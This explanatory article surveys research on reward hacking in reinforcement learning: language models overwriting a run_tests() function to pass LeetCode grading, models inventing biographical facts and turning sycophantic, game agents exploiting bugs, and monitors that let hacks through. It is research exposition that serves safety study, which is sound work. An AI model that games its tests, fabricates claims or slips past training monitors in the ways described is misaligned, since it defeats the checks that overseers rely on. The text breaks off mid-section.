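# Why some reinforcement learning runs discover reward hacks and others do not

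## What a training run is and why identical recipes can end differently

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program through repeated attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use this method to train language models to write code and do mathematics, because a computer can check the results easily. The check is rarely perfect, and a model sometimes learns to earn reward by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Chance partly determines whether and when this happens. Two training runs that start from the same model, with the same tasks and settings, can end with one model that exploits the flaw most of the time and another that hardly ever does.

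### One problem, two ways to full reward

*Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 LessWrong post from a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, describes a small experiment that trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Each prompt contains a problem and the statement that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but it does not show that function, which holds the real test cases. If the model's answer happens to define its own run_tests(), that definition overwrites the original, and the grading software calls the model's version. That version may contain only the word "pass", or print the results instead of checking them.

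Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, train on the same loophole and give the reward as a formula:

reward = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [the code passes the real tests or the loophole check]

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. A correct program earns 3.5, and so does a wrong program that includes its own lenient test. A wrong program without such a test earns 0.5.

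The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A rollout is one answer sampled at random from those probabilities, so the same policy can produce different rollouts on the same problem. In *Steering RL Training*, each training step collects 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems, scores them, and updates the policy. A run is the whole sequence of steps from the initial model to the final one, which in this paper is 200 steps, or 51,200 rollouts.

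The update follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. What counts in GRPO is how a rollout compares with the others on the same problem. The algorithm takes the average reward of the group, subtracts it from each rollout's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes that answer more probable in future and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose that two of sixteen rollouts earn 3.5 and the other fourteen earn 0.5. The average is 0.875, so the two winners stand 2.625 above it and the rest 0.375 below. Now suppose that one winner solved the problem and the other overwrote the tests. Their advantages are equal, and the update reinforces both with the same weight. (If all sixteen rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group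 gives no push in any direction.)

A recipe is everything the experimenter chooses. Deng and colleagues write it as R = (π₀, C, h), where π₀ is the initial policy, C is the curriculum (which problems the model sees and in what order), and h is the remaining settings, such as the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy. The recipe also includes the reward rule and the algorithm. A random number generator determines whatever the recipe leaves open. It starts from a number called the random seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. An experimenter repeats a recipe by changing only the seed. Deng and colleagues did this ten times for each of the eight recipes in their main test.

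The line between recipe and chance is partly a convention. Deng and colleagues also use a seed to shuffle their problems, but they treat each shuffled order as a separate recipe, so their repeated runs keep the order and differ in what the model happens to write. Reshuffling for every run would probably widen the measured spread. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) notes that, across the field, variability between runs depends on which components the experimenter allows to vary. Runs can also differ when the seed is fixed. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of an earlier experiment on preventing reward hacking, notes that leftover nondeterminism in its software can cause this.

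A different seed can lead to a different model by changing which answers are sampled, starting with the first steps. Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrites the tests, or tries to, in 0.09% of its answers. In one run, such an answer may appear early, on a problem where hardly any other answer passes. It receives a reward of 3.5 and a large advantage, which makes the policy slightly more likely to write its own tests. In the other run, no such answer may appear at that stage. The two runs then sample from different policies, and the difference can grow because a policy that hacks more often produces more hacks to reinforce. The final outcome can still be the same. In *Steering RL Training*, every observed run without a countermeasure ended in hacking, so chance affected only when it emerged.

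### Intended reward and measured reward

Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing the task that the experimenter wanted the reward to measure, and an exploit is the particular behaviour that achieves it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the mismatch into symbols. For a prompt x and an answer y, r\*(x, y) is the true objective, what the developers want, and r̃(x, y) is the proxy reward, what the training software computes. The proxy gap is

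Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

If a wrong program that compiles is really worth 0.5, then the answer that overwrites the tests has a gap of 0.5 − 3.5 = −3. Training uses only r̃, so the update does not account for this gap.

Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs only when optimizing the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. Under this definition, a model that cheats on the problems it could never solve, but still solves all the others, would not be reward hacking. Experiments on coding models mostly use the looser definition, which lets researchers label each rollout separately.

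To attach such labels, experimenters need a better check than the one that assigns the reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the check that assigns the reward the weak verifier and the better check the strong verifier. An answer that passes both is correct, an answer that passes only the weak one is a hack, and an answer that fails the weak one is a failure. In the LeetCode case, the strong verifier is the full set of real tests. It is also a proxy, though a much better one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists passing unit tests among the stand-ins for what people care about, which is working code.

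Papers define hacks differently, so the same rollouts can yield different hacking rates. *Steering RL Training* counts an answer as a hack only if it passes the model's own test function and fails the real tests. It puts correct solutions that come with their own test function in a separate class of attempted hacks. Deng and colleagues count a correct solution as a hack if the accompanying test function is harmful, for example because it would accept a placeholder that always returns 0.

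### Three probabilities behind one percentage

Even with the labels settled, "hacking rate" can mean different things. One is the chance that a single rollout hacks. This chance is specific to one policy at one step and changes during training. Deng and colleagues track it as H_t, the share of hacking rollouts at step t. The baseline rate is this chance before any training.

After training, the policy no longer changes, and evaluators can measure how often the finished model hacks on new tasks. This rate may differ from the last value of H_t, because a model can tie its exploit to details of the training tasks. For this reason, *Steering RL Training* replaces the name `run_tests` in its evaluation with one drawn from a list of ten similar names, such as `verify_answer`. The rates that evaluators publish for commercial models also describe finished models. For example, Rogero quotes a finding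 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test suite, MirrorCode. That figure describes only the model METR tested. If Anthropic had trained the model again with another seed, the rate might have been 80% or 20%, and testing Opus 4.6 further could not show which.

The per-run probability is the chance that a new run of the same recipe produces a hacking model. Each run counts as one observation, however many rollouts it contains. Estimating the probability requires a threshold for when a run counts as hacking. *SimHack* (Deng and colleagues) uses the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack, which it calls the onset. *Steering RL Training* counts a run as having "reward hacked" when hacks outnumber correct answers in a training step. A hypothetical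 step with 20% hacks, 10% correct answers and 70% failures would meet the threshold in *Steering RL Training* but fall far short of the one in *SimHack*. The estimate also requires a deadline, because a run that stops at step 200 without hacking might have started hacking at step 250 if it had continued.

Chan and colleagues make the same separation in their reliability measures, with one set for the spread across training runs and another for the spread across rollouts of a fixed policy. They also warn against summarizing training performance by its standard deviation, because results often cluster near either the starting level or the final level, with few in between.

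### What an average of 30% can hide

Two hypothetical recipes show how much information can be lost. An experimenter runs each recipe ten times and tests every finished model on 1,000 new tasks.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks per 1,000 tasks | 300 in all ten runs | 1,000 in three runs, 0 in seven |
| Average hacking rate | 30% | 30% |
| Lowest and highest run | 30% and 30% | 0% and 100% |
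| Runs whose model hacks on at least half of the tasks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Both recipes produce 3,000 hacks in 10,000 attempts, or 30%. If a share q of the runs learn the exploit, and their models use it at a rate h while the other models never do, the average hack rate is q × h. Recipe A has q = 1 and h = 0.3, and recipe B has q = 0.3 and h = 1. A recipe with q = 0.6 and h = 0.5 would also average 30%. Counting hacked runs does not by itself show how the recipes differ. If the threshold for calling a run hacked is a rate of one half, recipe A has no hacked runs, although every one of its models cheats on three tasks in ten.

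A developer who uses recipe B can train several models, test them and throw away the bad ones. This doesn't work with recipe A, because every new run has the same fault, so the developer has to change the recipe.

*Steering RL Training* reports a result close to recipe B, from three runs with a penalty for every answer that a monitor flagged as a hack. The monitor's accuracy was set to 90%. After training, the average hacking rate was 15%, with one hacked run. If the other two models hardly hacked, the third must have hacked on about 45% of the problems (three times 15%), so the average doesn't describe any of the three models.

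The number of training runs behind a published result therefore matters more than the number of test questions. A paper that trains one model with recipe B will report no hacking seven times out of ten, and testing that model on 100,000 tasks instead of 1,000 won't show that other runs of the recipe hack. Statistical tests can also understate this uncertainty. *Steering RL Training* averages 30 scores per problem for its significance tests, but those are ten samples from each of three trained models. They are good evidence of how those three models behave, but much weaker evidence of how a fourth model trained with the same recipe would behave. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of repeated trainings of the language model BERT, recommends a resampling method that accounts for uncertainty from both the training seeds and the limited test data.

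A range across seeds is more informative than an average. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that better monitors reduced hacking in two further environments from 70–100% across seeds to 0%. The range shows that every baseline run had a hacking rate of at least 70%, which an average alone would not show. A list of every run's result is better still, and it takes up little space when there are only three runs.

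### Where two runs can part

A run that ends in reward hacking goes through two stages. The first is discovery, when the run first samples an instance of the exploit that earns reward. The second is takeoff, when the exploit goes from rare to common. Two runs with the same recipe can diverge at either stage: one may never sample the exploit, or both may sample it but it becomes common in only one. Both stages depend on randomness, which has several sources besides sampling words, and these sources may not matter equally.

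Estimation means using a handful of finished runs to infer the per-run probability of hacking and its usual time of onset. This is hard because each run takes so much computing. Deng and colleagues estimate that one run of Qwen3-4B, a small model, takes about 49 hours on an A100, a type of graphics processor, so ten repeats of a single recipe take about 490 hours. Their full set of 325 runs, on that model and a smaller one, took about 9,000 hours. Few experimenters can repeat a large run ten times to see how often it goes wrong, which is why there is interest in prediction, or forecasting before a run begins how likely it is to end in hacking and at what step.

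## Exploits that only some runs of evolutionary search and game-playing agents find

Researchers observed reward hacking in game-playing programs and simulated evolution long before they trained language models with reinforcement learning. Most reports of these older cases describe one memorable run. To estimate the probability that a run finds an exploit, a reader also needs to know how many runs there were and how the others ended, which few sources give.

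### The Q*bert bug

The best-known case comes from Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between the platforms of a pyramid and must complete one level to reach the next. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it with an evolution strategy, a method that finds good network weights by random variation and selection. Their network's roughly 1.7 million weights start at random values, so two runs differ from the beginning. In each iteration, the program makes 798 copies of the current network, adds random noise to each copy's weights and lets each copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and shifts the current network's weights by a weighted average of the noise added to the best 50.

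The weighting depends only on rank. The copy ranked i gets a weight proportional to log(50.5) − log(i), which is about 8% of the total for the best copy and 0.02% for the fiftieth. A copy that hits a bug and scores a million points changes the network no more than one that ranks first with 8,000. One lucky game therefore has only a small effect, and later copies may have to hit the bug again before the network relies on it.

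Two exploits came out of this training. In one, the agent gathers some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the jump costs a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra one, so the agent can repeat the cycle over and over. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, tell the same story differently: there, a bug keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. (Chrabaszcz and Hutter are co-authors of that paper too, so the disagreement is odd.)

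The other exploit scores far more points. The agent completes the first level and then hops around seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game makes the platforms blink, and the agent rapidly gains points until the time limit ends the game with a score close to a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it had to roll over many times. Even the original developers did not know of the bug, though they had worked on a different version of the game.

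Chrabaszcz and colleagues never say how many runs found either exploit. They do publish scores for three runs with the same settings, each tested on 30 games after training:

| Run | Mean score | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 |
| Lowest | 5,137 | 4,094 |

Only the first row of the table fits the near-million bug. According to the paper, the same network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. If those 22 games earned about 6,000 points each and the other eight about 970,000, the mean would be roughly 263,000 and the standard deviation roughly 434,000, almost exactly the figures in the table. So one run in three very probably relied on the bug at the end of training. That count is still uncertain, because the researchers also trained three runs for each of five other settings of the number of copies kept, and the paper does not link the bug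 to a particular run. It does not link the trick with the enemy to a particular run either, and the scores do not show which run used it.

The number of runs that find the bug also depends on when the networks are tested. The researchers saved a copy of each network partway through training, at a point they label "1 hour", and tested it in the same way. None of the three averaged more than 8,000 points. If they had stopped training there, they would have counted no runs with the bug.

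The 22 failures in 30 test games all come from one trained network, so they don't measure how often training runs fail to find the exploit. The network always takes the action to which it assigns the highest value, and the games differ only in the random number of idle moves at the start, up to 30. That number determines whether the network's sequence of hops triggers the bug. The eight successes in 30 estimate the chance that this network exploits the bug in a single game. Testing too few games can miss the exploit entirely. The researchers monitored their runs during training with two games per iteration, and two games with this network would both score low about 54% of the time (22/30 squared).

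Runs of the same method gave much more consistent results on some other games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe this as a solution that the method reaches easily but has trouble leaving. To trigger the Q*bert bug, an agent must complete a level and then make the right hops, so it is less surprising that only some runs with equal training time find it.

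### Searches that never lose a rare find

An evolution strategy can sample something valuable and then drift away from it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents Go-Explore, a family of algorithms designed to prevent this in games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the game states it has reached, grouped by similarity, with the best known sequence of actions leading to each. It picks a state from the archive, restores the game to that state, takes random actions from there and adds any new states to the archive. A second phase trains a network on the best sequences.

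An archived state stays available for the rest of the search, and only a better route can replace the stored one. This should make independent searches agree more often, on exploits as well as on honest play. The published scores are of little use for checking this because most are averages of 50 searches for each of the hard games, or of 100 for the versions that use game-specific knowledge. The paper does give a count for Private Eye, another Atari game, where 4 out of 5 runs reliably reached the highest possible score. On Montezuma's Revenge, trained agents with game-specific knowledge averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of 1.2 million, and with the time limit removed one agent often passed 40 million. A score like that could come from skill or from a flaw in the game, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

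Go-Explore also makes it harder to count how many runs find an exploit, because in the version without game-specific knowledge, the second phase receives sequences from ten separate searches and can follow the best. Suppose a single search has a 10% chance of finding a high-scoring exploit. The chance that at least one of ten finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The final agent would then exploit the game in most repetitions of the whole procedure, even though 90% of individual searches miss the flaw.

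The algorithm in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) spreads a rare find even faster. It runs a group of game copies in parallel, 32 in some experiments, and takes random actions in each. A copy's turn ends as soon as it scores, which secures the points. At intervals, the algorithm resets the whole group to the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties by the novelty of the state. If a bug yields more points than anything else in reach, the first copy to hit it becomes the starting point for all the others at the next reset. Chance therefore affects almost only whether the bug is discovered, because the search rules then spread it, whereas in the evolution strategy chance affects both discovery and spread.

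### Stories without denominators

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital-evolution mailing lists for stories and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. One concerns GenProg, software that repairs faulty programs by mutating them and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still broken. One had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to that program and all the others.

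The story shows that the scoring code had a flaw, that random mutation could produce a program that exploited it, and that one such program in one generation was enough to invalidate the other programs' scores. It does not include how many times the researchers ran GenProg on this task, or in how many of those runs the files survived.

None of the exploit stories in the collection includes a count across runs, though two use adverbs that hint at frequency. In NERO, a video game with evolving robots, the robots "consistently" developed a wiggle that let them walk up walls they were supposed to go around. In an experiment on jumping, evolution "occasionally" produced creatures with tall, rigid bodies, which scored well for height without leaving the ground. The wording suggests that nearly every run would find the first exploit and many would miss the second, but it doesn't establish a probability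 for either, and "occasionally" might refer to creatures within a run as easily as to whole runs.

The only reported frequencies are for behaviour that nobody would call cheating. In Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, a function that checks whether two numbers are equal evolved in about half of the replicate populations. Each population reached it differently, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Some passed through mutations that at first made the programs worse at reproducing, in two cases halving a program's fitness. The populations that never evolved the function did not go through a suitable sequence of chance mutations in the time available.

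Another experiment separates luck during a run from differences present at its start. Researchers used a system called Aevol to evolve organisms that release a substance that benefits their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon lost the genes for it, but some kept them. When the researchers repeated this second stage many times from the same populations, those that had kept the genes kept them again. In these populations, the genes overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that removed the genes for the substance tended to break the metabolic genes too. If the researchers had run the second stage only once per population, the difference would have looked like chance.

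The exploit stories don't include how many runs were tried, partly because experimenters fix the simulator once they see a creature walk up a wall. They then have no reason to run the faulty version another twenty times. Lehman and colleagues also note that papers usually present the final successful experiments as if there had been no others. Their collection is convincing evidence that optimization finds flaws designers never imagined, in robots, lenses, aircraft brakes and program repair. But it doesn't show whether a typical flaw turns up in one run out of a hundred or in every run, because the story would be much the same in either case.

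### Nine farmers and eleven solvers

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, supplies what the anecdotes lack: many runs of the same recipe and a label for each seed. His main environment is DoorKey, a small grid in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, with more for a faster solution. The agent also receives a reward for relieving three artificial needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need h lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g at every step. Seeing a new view lowers the first need by 0.1, picking up an object resets the second to zero, and opening or closing a door resets the third. The three needs add up to a drive, and the reward for a step is the fall in that drive:

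D(h) = h²(explore) + h²(grasp) + h²(open)

reward at step t = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

An agent could try to exploit this by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, which Metoyer calls farming. Suppose the grasp need has climbed from 0 to 0.25 since the last pick-up. Picking up the key again gives a reward of 0.25², or 0.0625. But the agent has already received small negative rewards totaling −0.0625 as the need climbed, so it gains nothing overall from the loop. Over an episode, the total reward from the needs can never exceed the drive at the start, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

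Metoyer trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization) for two million steps per run. A run counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. A run that falls short of that counts as farming if the agent averages more than five rewarded repetitions per episode. Two other categories cover runs that only use up the clock and runs that fail in other ways. With g = 1/40, eleven of twenty seeds solved the task and nine farmed. Of the first six seeds in his list, four solved the task and two farmed, so an experiment with only those seeds would have put the farming rate at a third instead of 45%. An earlier batch of twenty other seeds with the same settings also produced nine farmers.

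How fast the needs grow changes the odds dramatically:

| Growth g per step | Runs that farm |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20, and 9 of 20 in the other batch |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10 |

At either end of this range, the recipe nearly determines the outcome, and a couple of runs would give the right impression. In the middle, the seed matters a great deal. A technical setting can also remove the split. PPO usually rescales the advantages within each small batch of experience, and when Metoyer switched this off at g = 1/40, all twenty runs solved the task, including the nine whose seeds had previously led to farming. Whether a seed leads to farming therefore depends on the recipe.

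The Q*bert bug gives an agent a higher score, but farming in DoorKey earns less than solving the task would. An agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer computed solutions for 200 layouts of the grid, and at every growth rate he trained, each layout had a solution that earned more than this. The farming agents he examined, from the runs with g = 1/20, fell far below the cap, with an average return of −0.936, because the other two needs stayed close to their maximum while the agent played with the key. Farming hardly qualifies as reward hacking under a definition that requires high reward, although the agent does repeat a rewarded action and neglect the task.

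Agents can also learn this exploit and later abandon it, so a count based only on final models would miss it. In a second environment, KeyCorridor, where the agent must fetch a ball from behind a locked door, repeated pick-ups rose early in training, to a median peak of 28 per episode at the fastest growth rate. By the end of training, the median had fallen below two, and all runs solved the task.

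It is not known why some DoorKey runs farm and others do not. Metoyer considered the possibility that some agents learn to farm before they first reach the goal and then never leave the loop. He tested this by starting agents in the room with the goal early in training, which should have cut the number of farmers to four or fewer out of twenty, but ten farmed. He also wrote a formula for how strongly the loop should attract agents, based on the growth rate, the size of the bonus and how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. For one setting with heavier discounting, the formula predicted at most two farmers in ten, but there were seven. He registered these predictions before training, which makes their failure informative, though the registration times are self-reported.

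The runs again have similar outcomes when the exploit becomes very easy. In another set of experiments, Metoyer let the agent tamper directly with its own reward by adding an action that resets all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 runs then solved DoorKey, against 71 of 80 with the same seeds and settings but without the action. The failed agents' choices stayed close to random rather than settling on the reset, and at the slower growth rate they chose it less often than chance would predict. Metoyer's tables label many of these runs as farming, but he does not count them as farmers, because an agent that wanders around for 600 steps picks up the key more than five times by accident. Penalizing each reset made the agents solve the task again. At the slower growth rate, with rescaling on, 1 of 20 runs solved it with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of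 0.1.

The two exceptions among the 80 both used seed 48, at different growth rates. If the outcomes were unrelated, the two would share a seed one time in twenty. Seed 48 is also one of the three that solved the task with the cost set to 0.01. The seed fixes part of an agent's early experience. With seed 45, for example, the agent first reached the goal at step 4,432 in all four tampering conditions. Seed 48 may have provided a lucky start that helped under different settings, but Metoyer did not test this, and without the tamper action the same seed produced one of the nine farmers.

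## Where language-model training runs split and where they agree

In Metoyer's DoorKey experiments, changing one setting could turn a near-even split between seeds into agreement. Language-model training runs show a similar contrast. *Steering RL Training* kept the model, the problems and the loophole fixed, and varied the measures against hacking.

Without protections against hacking, all runs ended in hacking, and hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps. The training set held 992 problems, and about a fifth of the model's answers to them were correct at the start. On new problems, the finished models hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases they solved the problem but still wrote their own test function, so they tried to replace the tests in about 93% of their answers. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time. The unprotected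 runs differed in one respect. Late in some of them, plain hacks replaced correct solutions that included an unnecessary test function, so the model solved fewer problems.

### Three runs for each countermeasure

Most of the countermeasures rely on a monitor, a program that flags suspected hacks during training. A penalty subtracts 3 points, the reward for a correct answer, from every flagged answer. Screening leaves flagged answers out of the update, so they don't push the policy in either direction. The researchers tried both methods with five monitors. One used the exact labels from the real tests, and two used the same labels with some flipped at random to simulate 90% and 70% accuracy. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the fifth was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge. The researchers ran each combination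 of method and monitor three times.

| Countermeasure | Runs that hacked |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 |
| Penalty, exact labels | 0 of 3 |
| Screening, exact labels | 0 of 3 |
| Penalty, 90% accurate labels | 1 of 3 |
| Penalty, probe | 0 of 3 |
| Screening, probe | 1 of 3 |
| Screening, judge | 2 of 3 |

(The zeros for exact labels follow from the average hacking rates, about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, which leave no room for a model that hacks often.)

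A second count includes the combinations missing from the table. With five monitors and three runs per monitor, only 1 of 15 penalty runs produced a model that hacked more than 20% of the time at evaluation, compared with 4 of 15 screening runs. The exact cutoff makes little difference because most models either hardly hacked or hacked 40 to 60% of the time.

The penalty run that failed shows how a run can tip over. Around step 50, a few hacks escaped the monitor and kept their full reward of 3.5, which lifted the average reward for hacking above the overall average. By about step 100, hacks made up a fifth of the rollouts, roughly 50 out of 256. With that many, the average settles near its expected value:

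0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A wrong answer without a hack earns only 0.5, so the update kept reinforcing hacks over honest failures. The same would happen in any run of the recipe once hacks were common. Hacks never became common in the other two runs, possibly because of luck with the first few. A single hack has a 10% chance of escaping a 90% accurate monitor, but if the policy produces five in a step, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the expected reward for hacking to −0.10, though it would also punish innocent answers more when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

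Three runs are also too few to rank the monitors. The single penalty run above 20% almost certainly had 90% accurate labels, because that condition averaged 15% over three models. If so, no penalty run with 70% accurate labels went above 20%, and the worse monitor appears to have protected the model better. Yet the payoffs favor hacking more under the worse monitor. At 70% accuracy it misses three hacks in ten, so the expected reward for hacking is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.4, compared with 0.8 at 90% accuracy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* repeated the comparison with ten seeds and found less hacking with the more accurate labels. The reversed order in the first experiment was probably due to chance.

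In inoculation prompting, the experimenter asks for the hack during training and removes the request afterwards, hoping that the model will tie the behavior to the request. *Steering RL Training* tried several such prompts. One told the model that its "sole objective" was to pass the evaluation tests, another invited it to exploit any loophole it saw, and a third described the loophole outright. Hacking during training is expected with this method, and only one run, which used the first prompt, failed to hack. The runs varied much more after the researchers removed the prompt, with some models rarely hacking and others hacking almost all the time. Combining the first prompt with the description of the loophole gave the best protection, but it also reduced the model's coding performance the most.

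The same method gave a cleaner result in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where a model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers arithmetically and can cheat by editing the file that checks its answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated almost 100% of the time during training with a prompt that spelled out this loophole, but almost stopped without the prompt. The explicit wording may have helped, since the LeetCode experiment also got its best protection from a prompt that described the loophole. But the models and tasks also differ, so the comparison can't settle why the LeetCode results varied so widely while the *Countdown-Code* models almost stopped cheating.

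The LeetCode researchers also tried other wordings of the problem and other loopholes, running each variation once. Every run learned to hack within 200 steps. One model was trained with a prompt explaining that run_tests() checks the answer with assertions and raises an error if a test fails, and it hacked only about 21% of the time. The clearer prompt could have caused the low rate, or the run could have been unusual. The researchers treat these results as tentative because their other runs ended so far apart.

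### Ten runs instead of three

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper listed by ICLR, presents the same coding environment and a medical one, and names variability across training runs as a remaining challenge. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* measures that variability. Its researchers ran each condition ten times and doubled the length of the coding runs to 400 steps. In these runs, the seed also shuffles the order of the problems.

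Without a monitor, all ten runs on the usual problems hacked. The researchers then kept the model, reward and loophole the same but replaced the training set with an easier one of the same size, on which the model initially scored 49% instead of 20%. On the easier set, six of ten runs hacked, and hacking came about 70 steps later on average.

The GRPO formula may explain why easier problems help. Suppose that one of sixteen answers to a problem is a hack. If three of the others are correct, which is typical of the harder set, the hack has an advantage of 1.73. If eight of the others are correct, its advantage falls to 0.88, because a reward of 3.5 is no longer unusual in the group. The hack is then reinforced about half as strongly, and the correct answers get a larger share of the total reinforcement. With the hack reinforced less, chance seems to have played a larger part in whether a run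 learned to hack. Continuing the easy runs to 800 steps changed the hacking rates only slightly, so the four runs that had not hacked by step 400 do not seem to have just needed more time.

Under screening with exact labels, hacking broke out in four of the ten runs even though the monitor removed every hack from the updates. This happened because a correct solution that also replaces the tests does not count as a hack, so it stays in the update with its full reward of 3.5. Training on such solutions strengthens the habit of writing a test function, and on a problem the model can't solve, the same habit produces a hack. Screening then removes the hack but does not discourage it.

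In the earlier experiment, none of the three runs with this countermeasure produced a model that hacked often, though the researchers noticed hacking rise slowly in some of them. Even if each run had a 40% chance of ending in frequent hacking, all three would avoid it 22% of the time (0.6³). The earlier runs were also half as long, which gave hacking less time to spread. Perfect screening failed almost half the time in longer runs of nearly the same recipe, but the earlier experiment alone could easily have led a reader to conclude that it works.

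### Invented facts, sycophancy and collapse

The ten-seed experiments also covered other kinds of unwanted behavior. In one, Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies of famous people. The reward combined three scores between 0 and 1, for detail, correctness and writing quality, with a small penalty for text that was too simple. The detail score was the number of checkable claims divided by 15, capped at 1. The correctness score was the share of those claims that the person's Wikipedia article supported, and another language model rated the writing quality. The researchers created a loophole by counting the detail score twice.

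The runs agreed closely. Averaged over ten seeds, the detail score rose from 0.30 before training to 0.96, while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11, because the models learned to fill their biographies with invented dates, places and awards. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* gives a standard error of 0.01 for the average detail score, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 across runs. Models trained with normal weights reached a detail score of 0.37, so every run with the loophole must have ended far above that level.

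The model can learn to invent facts a little at a time, without waiting for a rare discovery such as replacing a test function. Take a biography with four claims, one of them true, which is close to the average before training. Adding a fifth, false claim lowers correctness from 0.25 to 0.20, a loss of 0.05. But it also adds 1/15 to the detail score, which counts twice, so the reward gains 0.13 from detail. A biography with one more invented claim than the others therefore tends to get a higher reward, whichever seed produced it. Hacking also started much earlier here than in the coding task, which is one reason the researchers stopped these runs after 200 steps.

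In the medical experiment, patients' questions came with a leading suggestion that was wrong half the time. The model earned a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. It learned to be sycophantic, going along with wrong suggestions even though a correct answer would have earned twice as much. The researchers measured the average rate of sycophancy over ten seeds instead of counting sycophantic runs. The original model already agreed with some wrong suggestions, and the behavior grew gradually, so there was no clear point at which a run became sycophantic. The average could hide a few extreme models.

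A third kind of failure was collapse, in which a run produced hardly any correct answers and its model instead printed "Hello, world!", filled the page with blank lines or wrote garbled text. This happened in 12 of the paper's 670 training runs (1.8%), all on the coding task. Four of the 12 came from a single condition with only ten runs. That condition applied an especially heavy penalty, which rose in proportion to the probe's score to as much as twice the value of a correct answer. Nearly every answer lost some reward under this rule, so a useless answer with a low probe score could earn more than a serious attempt with a high one.

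### Five runs from a start where hacks are common

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives an example of near-total agreement between runs on a task much simpler than LeetCode. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits using a table in the prompt, then write out the resulting twelve digits. The reward checker tests only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint made up of an incorrect ten-digit sequence followed by the correct last pair, so a model that copies the hint gets full reward without doing the task.

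The model learned this trick before reinforcement learning, when the researchers trained it on written examples that included correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. After this training, 39.1% of its responses to test prompts were hacks and 30.5% were correct, so hacks made up 56.2% of the responses that the checker accepted. The researchers then ran GRPO from this one checkpoint with five seeds, for 20 rounds of 16 responses each.

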